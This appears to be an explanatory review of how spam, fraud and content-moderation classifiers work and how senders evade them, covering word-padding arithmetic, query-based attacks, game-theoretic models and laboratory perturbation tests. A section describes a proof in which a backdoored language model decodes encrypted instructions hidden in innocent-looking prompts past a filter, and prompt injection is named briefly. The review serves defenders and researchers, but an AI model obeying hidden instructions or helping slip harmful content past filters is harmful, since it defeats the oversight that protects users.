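# How harmful messages and transactions get past AI moderation, spam and fraud filters, and how robust the filters are

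## How automated filters decide, and what counts as evading one

Content moderation, spam filtering and fraud detection all use software to pick out the small share of posts, emails or payments that do harm, because there are too many for staff to check. Social media companies look for harassment, threats and scams. Email providers look for spam and phishing (messages that pose as a bank or an employer to obtain passwords), and banks and payment companies look for purchases with stolen cards. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), people produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. The fraud model at Stripe, a payment processor, has less than a tenth of a second to assess each purchase, as the engineer Ryan Drapeau explains in Stripe's *How we built it*. Some spammers and fraudsters adapt what they send to get past these filters.

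### From item to action

Each system relies on a classifier, a model that scores how likely each message or transaction is to be harmful. The classifier bases its score on features, which are measurable properties of the item. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (Bhowmick and Hazarika, 2016) describes how software usually prepares the text of an email. The software splits the text into words, drops very common ones such as "the", may reduce the rest to their stems, and turns the result into a list of numbers, one for each word in a fixed vocabulary. Much of the evidence comes from outside the text. In one analysis the paper cites, features from the header alone (the part of an email that records the sender, the mailing software and the route) were enough to filter out 92.5% of 10,024 junk messages. Features can also include the time of arrival, the number of links and the past record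 of the sending address.

For a payment, the features are the details of the purchase and their history. Stripe uses more than 1,000, including whether the cardholder's name fits the email address and how many cards have already appeared at the same IP address.

The threshold is the score above which the system blocks an item or sends it for review. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* describes scores from 0 to 99, where by default 65 or above counts as elevated risk and 75 or above as high risk. Stripe blocks high-risk payments unless the business chooses otherwise. It lets elevated-risk payments through, though on some plans the business can queue them for a person to check. Under the default settings, a fraudster therefore only needs to get a payment's score below 75, even if the payment still looks risky. Stripe is now moving from this single score to several specialised ones, each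 with its own threshold.

Moderation of posts usually has more stages. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey from Google (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), describes small, fast models that check everything, larger models that take the grey-area cases, and human reviewers who handle flagged content and appeals. Many services also use layered filtering, which combines the content score with other signals such as sender reputation, links and account behaviour. An item that gets past the content classifier in a laboratory test can therefore still be blocked on a live service, for example because the account that sent it is new.

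### The kinds of filter

The first spam filters were rules that people wrote by hand, such as "block any message that contains this word". Such rules are easy to understand but tedious to maintain, because spammers change their wording and somebody has to write new rules. Still, Bhowmick and Hazarika consider Symantec's rule-based Brightmail filter a success from 2004 until the end of that decade.

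Word-count statistics replaced the rule-writer's judgment with a tally. In 1998 Heckerman, Horvitz and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, used mail that people had already sorted to learn how probable it was that a new message was junk, and let the decision depend on the unequal costs of the two possible mistakes. The best-known method of this family, naive Bayes, adds up the evidence word by word:

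log-odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(genuine)] + the sum, over the words in the message, of log [P(word given spam) / P(word given genuine)]

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each later term is positive if its word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in genuine mail. The method is called "naive" because it treats words as independent. They aren't, but it still works surprisingly well. In the mail collection of the programmer Paul Graham, the word "sex" indicated a 97% probability of spam, or odds of about 32 to 1. Five words that are each twice as common in genuine mail as in spam would cancel those odds (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32).

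Neural networks came next. A model such as BERT represents each word based on the words around it, and engineers train it further on thousands of posts that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. Kath and colleagues judge these models good at detecting explicit slurs but weak on sarcasm, cultural context and "dog whistles", phrases that sound harmless to outsiders but that insiders recognise as insults. Labelling is also slow, so the training data tends to lag behind current slang.

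The newest type is the LLM moderator, a large language model asked to judge whether content breaks a rule. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which the model receives the post, a description of the policy and a prompt, and returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level. That system uses the labels to estimate how common violating content is, not to remove it. With some of these models, a platform can change its policy by rewriting the description, without any further training. A weakness of this flexibility is that the same model could rate an implicitly abusive sentence harmful under one prompt template and neutral under another, as one study in the survey by Kath and colleagues found.

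Such models were once used only for doubtful cases because of their cost, but they now handle a growing share of the work. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes new systems that cover the languages of 98% of people online and cope better with code words and regional slang. People still write the policies and decide the hardest cases. Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that large language models had replaced half of all human review requests at the company. To decide which cases should still go to a person, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) proposes a second model that estimates from the moderating model's output how far to trust it, and weighs that against how serious a mistake would be.

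Transaction models developed differently from text filters because a payment is a row of fields. Stripe began with logistic regression, which gives each field a weight and adds the weights up, much as naive Bayes does with words. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, so it can treat a large purchase as ordinary for an old customer and suspicious for a new one, which a weighted sum can't do. XGBoost, a widely used program, combines many small decision trees into one predictor, according to ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms*. Stripe ran XGBoost alongside a neural network until mid-2022, then switched to a neural network alone. Removing XGBoost without other changes would have lowered recall, the share of fraud caught, by 1.5%. Stripe considered that unacceptable, so its engineers redesigned the network to make up the loss. Training time fell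 by more than 85%, to under two hours.

### What counts as evasion

Evasion means changing a message or transaction so that the classifier passes it but it still serves its harmful purpose. Removing a threat from a message to get it past the filter doesn't count. The recipient must still understand the altered message, or the fraudster must still profit from the altered payment.

The second condition depends on the material. Researchers who attack image classifiers often look for changes too small for a person to notice, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST. Text can't be changed as gradually, because there is nothing halfway between one word and the next, so the requirement is that the meaning survives. This is easier for the attacker in one respect, because a reader can notice that a message looks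 odd and still understand it. A change to a transaction must be feasible, meaning that the attacker can make it and the record stays valid. A thief can choose what to buy with a stolen card but can't rewrite the card's past purchases. Two studies of network security found that methods borrowed from image research produced infeasible examples when applied directly.

Most experiments report an attack success rate, the share of altered harmful items that pass the classifier. Unless the researchers also checked that the altered items kept their meaning, this rate may include text too garbled to persuade anyone.

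Poisoning corrupts the data a classifier learns from, whereas evasion changes the item and leaves the classifier alone. The older spam literature blurs the two. Bhowmick and Hazarika use "Bayesian poisoning" for padding spam with ordinary words, which is evasion by Vassilev and colleagues' definition. The older name isn't entirely wrong, though, because a message that evades the filter can later poison it. If the recipient marks the padded message as spam and the filter retrains on it, the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and becomes more likely to block genuine mail.

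Disguises differ in what they change:

- **Characters.** The sender alters how a word is written, so that a person still recognises it and the classifier finds no match in its vocabulary.
- **Words.** The sender replaces telling words or adds innocent ones, which shifts the balance of evidence.
- **Phrasing.** The sender expresses the same content indirectly, through euphemism or irony for instance, and leaves the classifier little that resembles its training examples.
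- **Context.** The harmful meaning depends on something outside the item, such as a shared code or an earlier conversation, so a classifier that sees the item alone lacks the part that matters.
- **Transaction fields.** The fraudster changes details within their control, such as the amount or the timing, until the record resembles ordinary purchases.
- **The explanation given to a reviewer.** The sender supplies a false account of what the content is for, or hides instructions to the AI that reads it (prompt injection).

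Some defences target a particular class. Normalisation converts text to a standard form before classification, for example by removing invisible characters, so it helps against the first class but hardly at all against irony. Adversarial training, in which engineers train the classifier on altered items as well as ordinary ones, is more general, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that it usually makes the classifier somewhat less accurate on unaltered material.

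The difficulty of evading a filter also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the attacker can see inside the model. In a black-box test, the attacker sees only the model's decisions, which is closer to an ordinary spammer's position. A static test uses a fixed set of items written before anyone tries the classifier. In an adaptive test, the tester revises items in response to the classifier's decisions, up to a set number of tries called the query budget. Real attackers are also limited, by their supply of accounts, stolen cards and time. Because a static test doesn't allow revision, a high score on one is weak evidence that the classifier will stop an attacker who can try again.

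### Missed items and false alarms

A classifier can err by passing a harmful item (a missed item, or false negative) or by flagging a harmless one (a false alarm, or false positive). Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 messages, of which 10,000 (1%) are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.5% of the 990,000 harmless ones. Senders then start disguising the harmful messages, and the catch rate drops to 50%. The service lowers the filter's threshold until it catches 95% again, but the filter now wrongly flags 3% of harmless messages.

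| Situation | Missed items | False alarms | Share of flagged messages that are harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No disguise | 500 | 4,950 | 66% |
| Disguise, same threshold | 5,000 | 4,950 | 50% |
| Disguise, lower threshold | 500 | 29,700 | 24% |

The last row has as few missed items as the first, but the disguise now harms people who send harmless messages, which the catch rate doesn't show. To recover 4,500 harmful messages, the service wrongly flags 24,750 more harmless ones, between five and six for each harmful message recovered.

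These figures are invented, but harm really is rare, so it matters whether mistakes are counted as a share of all messages or only of those flagged. In the first row, false alarms are about 0.5% of all messages but a third of those flagged. Meta publishes both kinds of figure. Its integrity report for late 2025 put wrong removals at less than 0.1% of all content, which amounts to hundreds of billions of pieces. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the share of enforcement that was correct, about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. The share of mistakes can be even higher in fraud detection. Stripe gave figures in 2023 of about one fraudulent payment in 1,000 and 0.1% of good payments wrongly blocked. In a million payments, that makes 1,000 frauds and 999 false alarms, so even a model that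 stopped every fraud would be wrong in about half of its blocks.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a filter when harmful cases are rare. In the worked example, a filter that passed everything would be right 99% of the time. Fraud researchers often prefer PR-AUC, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a model ranks the rare harmful cases above harmless ones, regardless of the threshold.

Where the threshold should stand depends on what each mistake costs. If an item is harmful with probability p, blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm, and passing it has an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed item. Blocking is the better choice once p exceeds

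cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed item)

If losing an important email is nine times as bad as seeing one more advertisement, a filter should block a message only when the probability that it is spam is at least 0.9. *Raising the Baseline for High-Precision Text Classifiers* adds that this threshold is right only if the filter's probabilities are accurate. Disguising a scam makes the filter's estimate too low, and if the scam scores 0.2, the filter will let it through at any sensible threshold.

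Businesses make this choice openly. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* describes a setting that lets merchants favour protection, revenue, or a balance of the two. An optional control automatically lowers the blocking threshold while an account is under attack and restores it afterwards. While the threshold is lowered, the filter operates as in the third row of the table, and some honest customers will have their payments blocked.

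Meta moved in the opposite direction in January 2025, when it loosened both its rules and its enforcement. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had halved, while violating content stayed about as rare as before in most problem areas. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that violent content, bullying and harassment had increased on Facebook. The drop in mistakes and the rise in these violations are both what the arithmetic predicts, but Meta changed its rules and its enforcement together, so the figures can't show how much of either change came from the thresholds.

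## What theory says about filters and opponents who adapt

Lowering the threshold, as in the worked example above, counters a disguise that senders have already chosen. On a live service, senders can then change their disguise, and the people who run the filter can adjust it again. Since 2004, computer scientists have modelled this as a game, a situation in which each side's best move depends on what the other does. The models show which filters an opponent can evade easily and how a defender can respond, though real senders and services only partly meet the models' assumptions.

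### How innocent words cancel suspicious ones

Naive Bayes adds up log-odds, which is the same as multiplying odds. Each word has a likelihood ratio, its probability in spam divided by its probability in genuine mail. Suppose spam and genuine mail are equally common, so the odds start at 1 to 1, and the filter blocks a message when the odds of spam reach 20 to 1 (a probability of about 95%).

A message contains three suspicious words with likelihood ratios of 8, 5 and 4. The odds are 8 × 5 × 4 = 160 to 1, and the filter blocks it. The sender then adds five reassuring words, each half as common in spam as in genuine mail. Every one of them halves the odds:

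160 × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 5

At odds of 5 to 1, the message passes with its three suspicious words and sales pitch intact. Four reassuring words would have been enough, since three bring the odds exactly to the threshold. The filter still rates the message 83% likely to be spam, but lets it through because the threshold is set high to protect genuine mail. If the service lowered the threshold to 4 to 1, the sender could add a sixth reassuring word.

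The weakness is that reassuring evidence anywhere in the message offsets suspicious evidence elsewhere, and the sender can add as much of it as they like. (Some classifiers ignore reassuring evidence for this reason, including those that Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained.)

A filter that retrains on padded spam starts to count the added words as evidence of spam, and the shift can be large. Suppose a word appears in 4% of genuine messages and 2% of spam. Its spam-to-genuine ratio is 0.5, so it counts as evidence that a message is genuine. If every spammer starts adding the word, it appears in 100% of spam and the ratio rises to 25, which is enough on its own to block an otherwise neutral genuine message.

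### The filter and the spammer as players

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, turned this contest into a formal model with two players. The filter earns something for each correct decision and loses something for each mistake, with a separate price for false alarms. The spammer gains when a spam message gets through and pays for every change made to it. Part of that price is lost sales, since a heavily altered advertisement sells less. The spammer therefore looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets the message past the filter, and makes them only if

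cost of the changes < gain from getting the message through

If each added word in the example above costs the spammer one unit, the cheapest disguise costs four. A spammer who values delivery at three units would leave the message as it is, even though a successful disguise exists.

The filter can then anticipate the disguise. For each message that arrives, it works out which original spam messages a spammer would have turned into this one, and adds up how common those originals are:

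P(message received, given spam) = the sum of P(original, given spam), over all originals that the spammer would have turned into this message

An innocent-looking message counts as suspicious if it is what a common piece of spam would look like after the cheapest disguise.

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knew the other's costs and that the spammer knew every word probability in the filter. The spammer also believed that the filter was an ordinary one, so the filter had the last move. They tested the idea on a collection of 2,412 genuine messages and 481 spam messages, allowing the spammer up to 20 word changes per message in two of the three scenarios. With a false alarm priced at ten times a missed item, the filters missed the following numbers of spam messages:

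| What the spammer does | Missed by ordinary naive Bayes | Missed by the filter that expects disguise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 94 | not reported |
| Adds words, each at the same cost | 481 (all of them) | 93 |
| Adds words, with longer words costing more | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Anticipating the spammer's changes undid all of the damage from added words and most of the damage from synonyms. False alarms fell too, from two to none when the spammer added words. The filter is designed on the assumption that spammers disguise their messages, so it is more likely to pass a suspicious message that is undisguised. This is risky outside the model. The formula gives a blatant advertisement zero probability of being spam if a spammer could easily have disguised it, so the filter would pass the mail of any spammer who didn't bother.

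When a filter and a spammer both keep adapting, the game between them can have an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one always exists when every change to a message is either impossible or carries a penalty of one unit, but finding it requires the exact probability of every possible message. Computing an equilibrium is infeasible in general because the number of possible strategies grows doubly exponentially with the number of features. They simulated the repeated game instead, and in the version where the spammer adds words, the two sides never settled on fixed strategies. The filter stopped treating overused words as signs of legitimate mail, the spammer dropped them, and two rounds later the filter treated them as signs of legitimate mail again. The filter that anticipated the spammer still did better than plain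 naive Bayes in every round.

### How many tries it takes

Real spammers can't see the filter's word probabilities, but they can open an account with the email provider and check which of their own messages arrive. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many such test messages an opponent needs to find a disguise that gets past the filter with close to the smallest possible change to the message.

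In Lowd and Meek's model, the filter never changes, and the opponent sees only whether it blocks or passes an item. The opponent knows which features the filter might use and what each change costs, and starts with one blocked item and one that passes. Lowd and Meek call a filter easy to reverse-engineer if the number of tries grows only polynomially (as a fixed power, such as the square) with the number of features and the length of the filter's description.

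They proved their main results for linear classifiers, which give each feature a weight and block an item when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > T

Here the x's are the item's features, the w's are their weights and T is the threshold. Naive Bayes and logistic regression both have this form.

When features can take any value, as an amount can, and the cost of a change is proportional to its size, the opponent can get as close to the minimum cost as they like with a polynomial number of tries. Effects and costs both add up across features, so the lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the most effect per unit of cost. The opponent needs only a good estimate of which feature that is. The proof lets that feature change as much as necessary, which a real payment would rarely allow, because a thief who gets past the filter by reducing a purchase to almost nothing gains almost nothing.

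For yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, Lowd and Meek assumed that every change counts equally. An opponent can then find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes in a polynomial number of tries. Understanding the filter can be very hard, but the opponent doesn't need to understand it to get a message past it. Deciding whether a particular word can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

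Some filters resist this kind of search. Lowd and Meek's example, which would be useless for email, is a filter that passes exactly two items and blocks everything else. An opponent who knows one of the two can find the other only by luck or by trying an exponential number of items.

They also tried the method on two linear filters, naive Bayes and a maximum-entropy model (a form of logistic regression). Both were trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages and had almost 290,000 features. The simulated opponent never found a usable starting point in 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against the maximum-entropy model. In the remaining runs, the disguise was usually within 17% of the minimum cost and never more than 50% above it. The median number of test messages ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words available to the opponent. A polynomial number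 of test messages can therefore still be more than one sender could send without the provider noticing. Later experiments have measured how well opponents do with far fewer.

In a companion paper, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, compared opponents who test words on the filter with opponents who guess from public collections of text. They counted how many added words would get half of the currently blocked spam through:

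| Opponent | Words needed against naive Bayes | Words needed against maximum entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best guess, no test messages | 112 | 149 |
| About 3,000 to 4,000 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| About 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

Adding random dictionary words to a message made it look more like spam, probably because so many spammers had already tried them. Both filters wrongly flagged 10% of genuine mail in these tests, which Lowd and Meek put down partly to users' labelling mistakes. They didn't check whether people would still respond to an advertisement with a hundred stray words in it.

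The maximum-entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, yet nine well-chosen words were enough to defeat it because it put a lot of weight on a few words. Accuracy on ordinary mail is thus a poor guide to how hard a filter is to evade. In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) measure this separately as "hardness of evasion", the average minimum number of changes that gets a harmful item through. They point out that cutting a filter's vocabulary can lower this number without reducing accuracy.

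Lowd and Meek found only one effective remedy, which was frequent retraining. Before retraining, added words cut the amount of spam that the filters blocked by 63% to almost 100%. After retraining on examples of the padded spam, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack. The filter moved last in this test, as it did in the game of Dalvi and colleagues. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that a service can retrain faster than spammers find new words.

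### When the designer moves first

A different line of theory assumes that the filter is public and that everybody will react to it. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues model a designer who publishes a classifier and people who then decide whether changing the data it uses about them is worth the effort or expense. The designer wants to classify people correctly as they were before any change. Economists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game. According to *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020), Brückner and Scheffer applied such a game to spam filtering in 2011.

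A person gets +1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, so they gain 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance. They change their features only if they lose less than 2 by doing so. A designer who knows how much people lose by each change can work out who will change their features to meet any given acceptance threshold, and set the threshold accordingly.

Hardt and colleagues introduce the idea with the example of a school that notices pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school admits pupils by the number of books at home, parents will buy books. Suppose it wants pupils from homes with more than 50 books, and a place is worth the price of 20 books to any family. If the school sets the bar at 50, families with 31 books or more will buy enough to get in. If it sets the bar at 70, families with more than 50 will still buy any books they need to reach it, but other families will no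 longer find it worthwhile. The school then admits exactly the pupils it wanted, even though anyone could cheat. Deserving families may have to buy up to 19 useless books, but the model leaves out this burden because it measures only how accurately the school selects pupils.

This works whenever the costs are "separable", which roughly means that every state has a price and moving to a more expensive one costs the difference. The best classifier is then a single threshold on that price, and the designer can find it efficiently from labelled examples. For spam, the cost of a change is the value that the message loses. A sender can easily delete a link to a malicious site, but the message is then worth little. A filter is more robust when it relies on features like this link, which the spammer can't remove without losing money, than when it relies on wording that the spammer can change without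 losing anything.

Hardt and colleagues tested the approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using rough guesses of how hard each change would be for a spammer. Their classifier beat a standard one even when the guesses were far off and there was little gaming.

Hardt and colleagues proved that for general costs, even closely approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems above. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* calls separable costs a strong and somewhat unrealistic requirement, because they imply that moving between any two states is free in at least one direction. Designers also rarely know what a change costs the other side. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), the designer starts without this knowledge, publishes a new classifier each round and learns from how people respond.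 *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still describes the search for the best overall classifier as intractable, and defines a weaker, local optimum as an alternative.

Hardt and colleagues doubt that keeping a filter secret is a robust defense, because details leak and outsiders can learn a lot from the filter's decisions alone. The results on how many tries an opponent needs support this view for linear filters. Secrecy still forces an opponent to spend resources on each test message, which is sometimes enough to protect the service.

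### Evasion that doesn't pay

For a spammer who wants money, getting past the filter is only one part of the calculation:

profit per message = share delivered × share of recipients who buy × profit per sale − cost of sending and disguising

A disguise that gets more messages delivered can make each one less likely to produce a sale. Suppose disguised wording raises delivery from 10% to 40% but makes the advertisement so odd that recipients are only a fifth as likely to buy. Sales fall to 4 × 1/5 = 80% of what they were, even before subtracting the cost of the disguise. A laboratory test that counted only deliveries would show a fourfold increase in evasion.

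Spam's profit margins can be thin. In 2008 researchers at Berkeley and San Diego took over part of a working spam network and tracked its advertisements for an online pharmacy. *value of spam* (2008) reports that about 350 million messages led to 28 sales, or one for every 12.5 million. If each sale had made a profit of 50 dollars (an invented figure), a million messages would have earned four dollars. Any measure that added more than four dollars to the cost of a million messages would have ended the campaign, however many of them still reached an inbox.

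It is less clear how profitable the business was. The researchers saw only about 1.5% of the network's messages, from which they estimated that the whole network's revenue was perhaps 3.5 million dollars a year. KDnuggets' *Study shows how spammers cash in* (2008) reported millions of pounds in profit, but the researchers thought the margin might be thin enough to make spammers sensitive to small changes in cost.

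The same arithmetic applies to the test messages an opponent sends to probe a filter. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million advertisements through, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. A large provider that uses one filter for everybody is therefore the more rewarding target, unless it can make accounts and test messages expensive.

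This kind of protection depends on the attacker's motive and how much a success is worth to them. At the pharmacy's rate of success, a fraud that brought in 50,000 dollars per victim would earn 4,000 dollars per million messages, so it could remain profitable at far higher costs. Someone who wants to threaten a former partner isn't seeking profit and may spend hours getting a single message through.

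### A proof that some filters must fail

The opponents discussed so far exploit weaknesses of particular filters. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that in some settings every efficient filter fails. They study filters that guard a large language model by checking either users' prompts or the model's answers.

The main theorem assumes a powerful, untrusted model and a filter that must run much faster than the model. The filter's designers can test prompts on the model but can't see inside it. The filter must also let ordinary prompts through, and these must be varied. Under these conditions, for some model and some source of harmful prompts, no such filter can reliably tell the harmful prompts from innocent ones.

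The proof hides an instruction in the choices that go into ordinary text. A program that writes innocent prompts picks at random among the many forms each one can take. If an encrypted instruction replaces those random picks, the prompt looks like any other, because well-encrypted text is indistinguishable from randomness without the key. The model in the proof is built to recover the picks, decrypt the instruction and obey it. It behaves normally on nearly all other prompts, so testing it is unlikely to reveal the hidden behavior.

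The filter could do the same decoding if it had time. To prevent this, the proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to set and slow to solve. The solver has to compute

r^(2^t) mod n

that is, square the number r again and again, t times in all, keeping only the remainder after division by n. The number n is the product of two large primes. Whoever knows the primes can take a shortcut, while everybody else is assumed to need all t steps in sequence, however many computers they have. If t is large enough, the model can finish and the faster filter can't. Decades of experience support this assumption, though nobody has proved it. A quantum computer could break this particular puzzle, and cryptographers have built others on problems that are meant to resist one.

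Two further theorems cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, including one more powerful than the model, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker. In one, the attacker and the model share a secret key, and the proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. In the other, the model has a public key, and the proof assumes that public-key encryption is secure. A fourth theorem shows that a model's harmful answers can be indistinguishable from safe ones even to a filter with more computing time than the model. In that theorem, however, an answer counts as harmful because an idealised judge, which neither the filter nor the model can consult, would find something hidden in it.

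Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main theorem may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before. They cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that seemed purely theoretical until thieves used it in 2016 to take more than 60 million dollars. That is a fair reason to distrust guarantees, but the theorem shows only that such models can exist. Ball and colleagues' conclusion that external filters can't achieve safety is sound if it means that no such filter can guarantee safety for an arbitrary unexamined model. The theorem gives no estimate of how often a filter on a real service will fail.

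### Messages that a person has to read

The proof applies poorly to most spam, scams and abuse. The hidden instruction works because its recipient is a machine that can recover the random picks and solve the puzzle. A scam has to persuade a stranger who has no key and won't do any decoding, so the persuasive content must be readable as it stands, and the filter can read it too. The advantage in computing power is also reversed, since the filter can try far more ways of decoding a message than its human reader would.

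Something like the shared-key theorem does apply when the recipients are insiders. Two people with an agreed code can send a message worded exactly like an innocent one. They don't need cryptography, and a better language model wouldn't stop them. Some scams are similar, such as a false invoice that differs from a genuine one only in who owns the bank account. In such cases the service has to rely on layered filtering.

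The theorem is more relevant in practice when an AI system reads the message and acts on it, because the system can decode things that a person can't, and a service may well check its input with a smaller, faster model to save money. The attack still works only if the system decodes the hidden instruction and follows it. Experiments are needed to find out whether current systems do.

### From the proofs to live services

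A filter can be easy to evade even when a hardness result applies to it. NP-hardness concerns the worst case and the exact answer, but a spammer needs only a good answer in the usual case. The spammer's problem in the model of Dalvi and colleagues is NP-hard, yet an approximate method solved it in at most about half a second per message. Lowd and Meek's opponent can't always find out which words matter, but can still find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes.

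Lowd and Meek's theorems, which favour the attacker, cover only linear filters that stay fixed. Lowd and Meek left open whether what an attacker learns about a filter is still useful after the filter is retrained. Neural networks and LLM moderators aren't linear, so the theorems don't show whether they are easy or hard to evade.

Nearly all of these models also need a figure for how much each change hampers the attacker, and this is their least realistic part. Counting altered words is convenient, but some words matter far more to a sales pitch than others. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about malicious software. Every pixel of an image is equally easy to alter, but some features of a program are much harder to change than others without breaking it. For messages, the figure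 depends on whether people still understand and believe the altered text, which only a test with readers can measure.

The defender of a deployed system can use a proof to identify which assumption to break. Lowd and Meek's opponent needs a fixed filter and many tries, so a service can undermine the theorem's assumptions by retraining the filter and limiting new accounts. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the spammer stops when the disguise costs more than it earns, so a service has reason to look for signals that are expensive to fake. If a harmful message and a harmless one are identical, the service can look at who sent them instead of collecting better training text.

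## Laboratory tests on fixed sets of disguised text

The theorems on linear filters don't cover neural filters, but static tests can show how well neural filters cope with disguised text. Researchers take messages that a classifier handles well, alter them in a chosen way, and count how many more it gets wrong. Recent tests cover spam filters, phishing detectors and moderation models. Nearly all the classifiers did worse on the altered text, but the drop ranged from almost nothing to complete failure, depending on the kind of change and how the researchers chose what to alter.

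### Altered words in spam

Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, compared six neural filters on three public email collections. They included an LSTM, which processes text word by word while keeping a memory of earlier words, and a CNN, which detects short patterns. Two others were a transformer trained from scratch and DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT already trained on a large amount of general text. On the Enron collection, about 34,000 emails built around the mailboxes of the energy company's staff, all six filters classified at least 97% of unaltered emails correctly.

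To choose which words to alter, the researchers gave the LSTM one word at a time and noted how strongly each suggested spam. They then used these scores to select 3% of the words in the collection. In the letter-level tests they changed 30% of the letters in each selected word. Four of the filters had the following accuracy:

| Change | LSTM | CNN | Transformer | DistilBERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
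| None | 99% | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| Words replaced by synonyms | 96% | 97% | 97% | 94% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 85% | 88% | 90% | 73% |
| Random letters inserted | 64% | 77% | 85% | 64% |
| Words deleted | 65% | 78% | 86% | 81% |
| Words replaced by a marker for "unknown word" | 55% | 89% | 86% | 55% |

About half of the test emails were spam, so 55% is barely better than guessing. We can't work out from these figures what share of the spam got through, because Hotoğlu and colleagues altered genuine mail as well as spam, and their text contradicts their tables about which errors are missed spam and which are false alarms.

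The choice of which words to change mattered as much as the kind of change. When the researchers selected words by a different score, taken from a filter's internal weights, replacing them with the unknown-word marker reduced the LSTM's accuracy only to 87% and DistilBERT's to 90%. The LSTM's drop to 55% with the original scores is partly due to the set-up, because those scores came from the LSTM. DistilBERT's accuracy fell just as far, even though the scores didn't come from it.

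The good results for synonyms are weak evidence of robustness, because many of the selected words had no synonym and this test therefore changed much less text than the others. Synonyms alone got most of the spam past the naive Bayes filter of Dalvi and colleagues.

Older, word-based filters seem to have had a different weak point. Hotoğlu and colleagues summarise a 2019 study, which shares two authors with theirs, that tried four kinds of change on naive Bayes and on a support vector machine (another classifier that weighs words). Splitting up words and obscuring their spelling had little effect, while adding or substituting words sharply reduced accuracy. This fits how naive Bayes works, since it ignores words it doesn't recognise but lets innocent words offset suspicious ones. In 2018, by contrast, Gao and colleagues reduced the accuracy of neural filters on Enron mail from 99% to 40%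 with small changes to letters. The studies altered different numbers of words and chose them differently, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

### Innocent text added to spam

Adding reassuring words to spam was the classic attack on filters that count words. Neural networks that take word order into account might be expected to resist it, and most of those tested by Hotoğlu and colleagues did. When the researchers added a genuine-looking sentence to each spam email, five of the six filters lost less than eight percentage points of accuracy. The paper's figures for the sixth, the CNN, are inconsistent with one another.

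Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, got much larger effects with GPT-2 and BERT, two language models from 2018 and 2019 that they trained further on spam. They picked eleven words that appeared only in genuine Enron mail and that had most influenced a support vector machine, so they chose the words without consulting the models under test. They then inserted all eleven at different points in the spam. The models missed the following shares of it:

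| Position of the added words | GPT-2 | BERT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No added words | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| End of the email | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| After the third sentence | 10.2% | 13.1% |
| After the second sentence | 25.0% | 16.9% |
| After the first sentence | 32.8% | 34.5% |
| Start of the email | 100% | 100% |

Tang and Li attribute the pattern to how language models process text, in which early words affect how they interpret later ones. At least part of it has a simpler explanation, which is that Tang and Li cut every email to its first 32 tokens (words or parts of words) to save computation. Eleven unusual words at the start could fill most of that space, so the model may have seen little or none of the spam. Words added at the end of a long email would have been cut off and had no effect. The 100% figure therefore can't be applied to a filter that reads whole messages.

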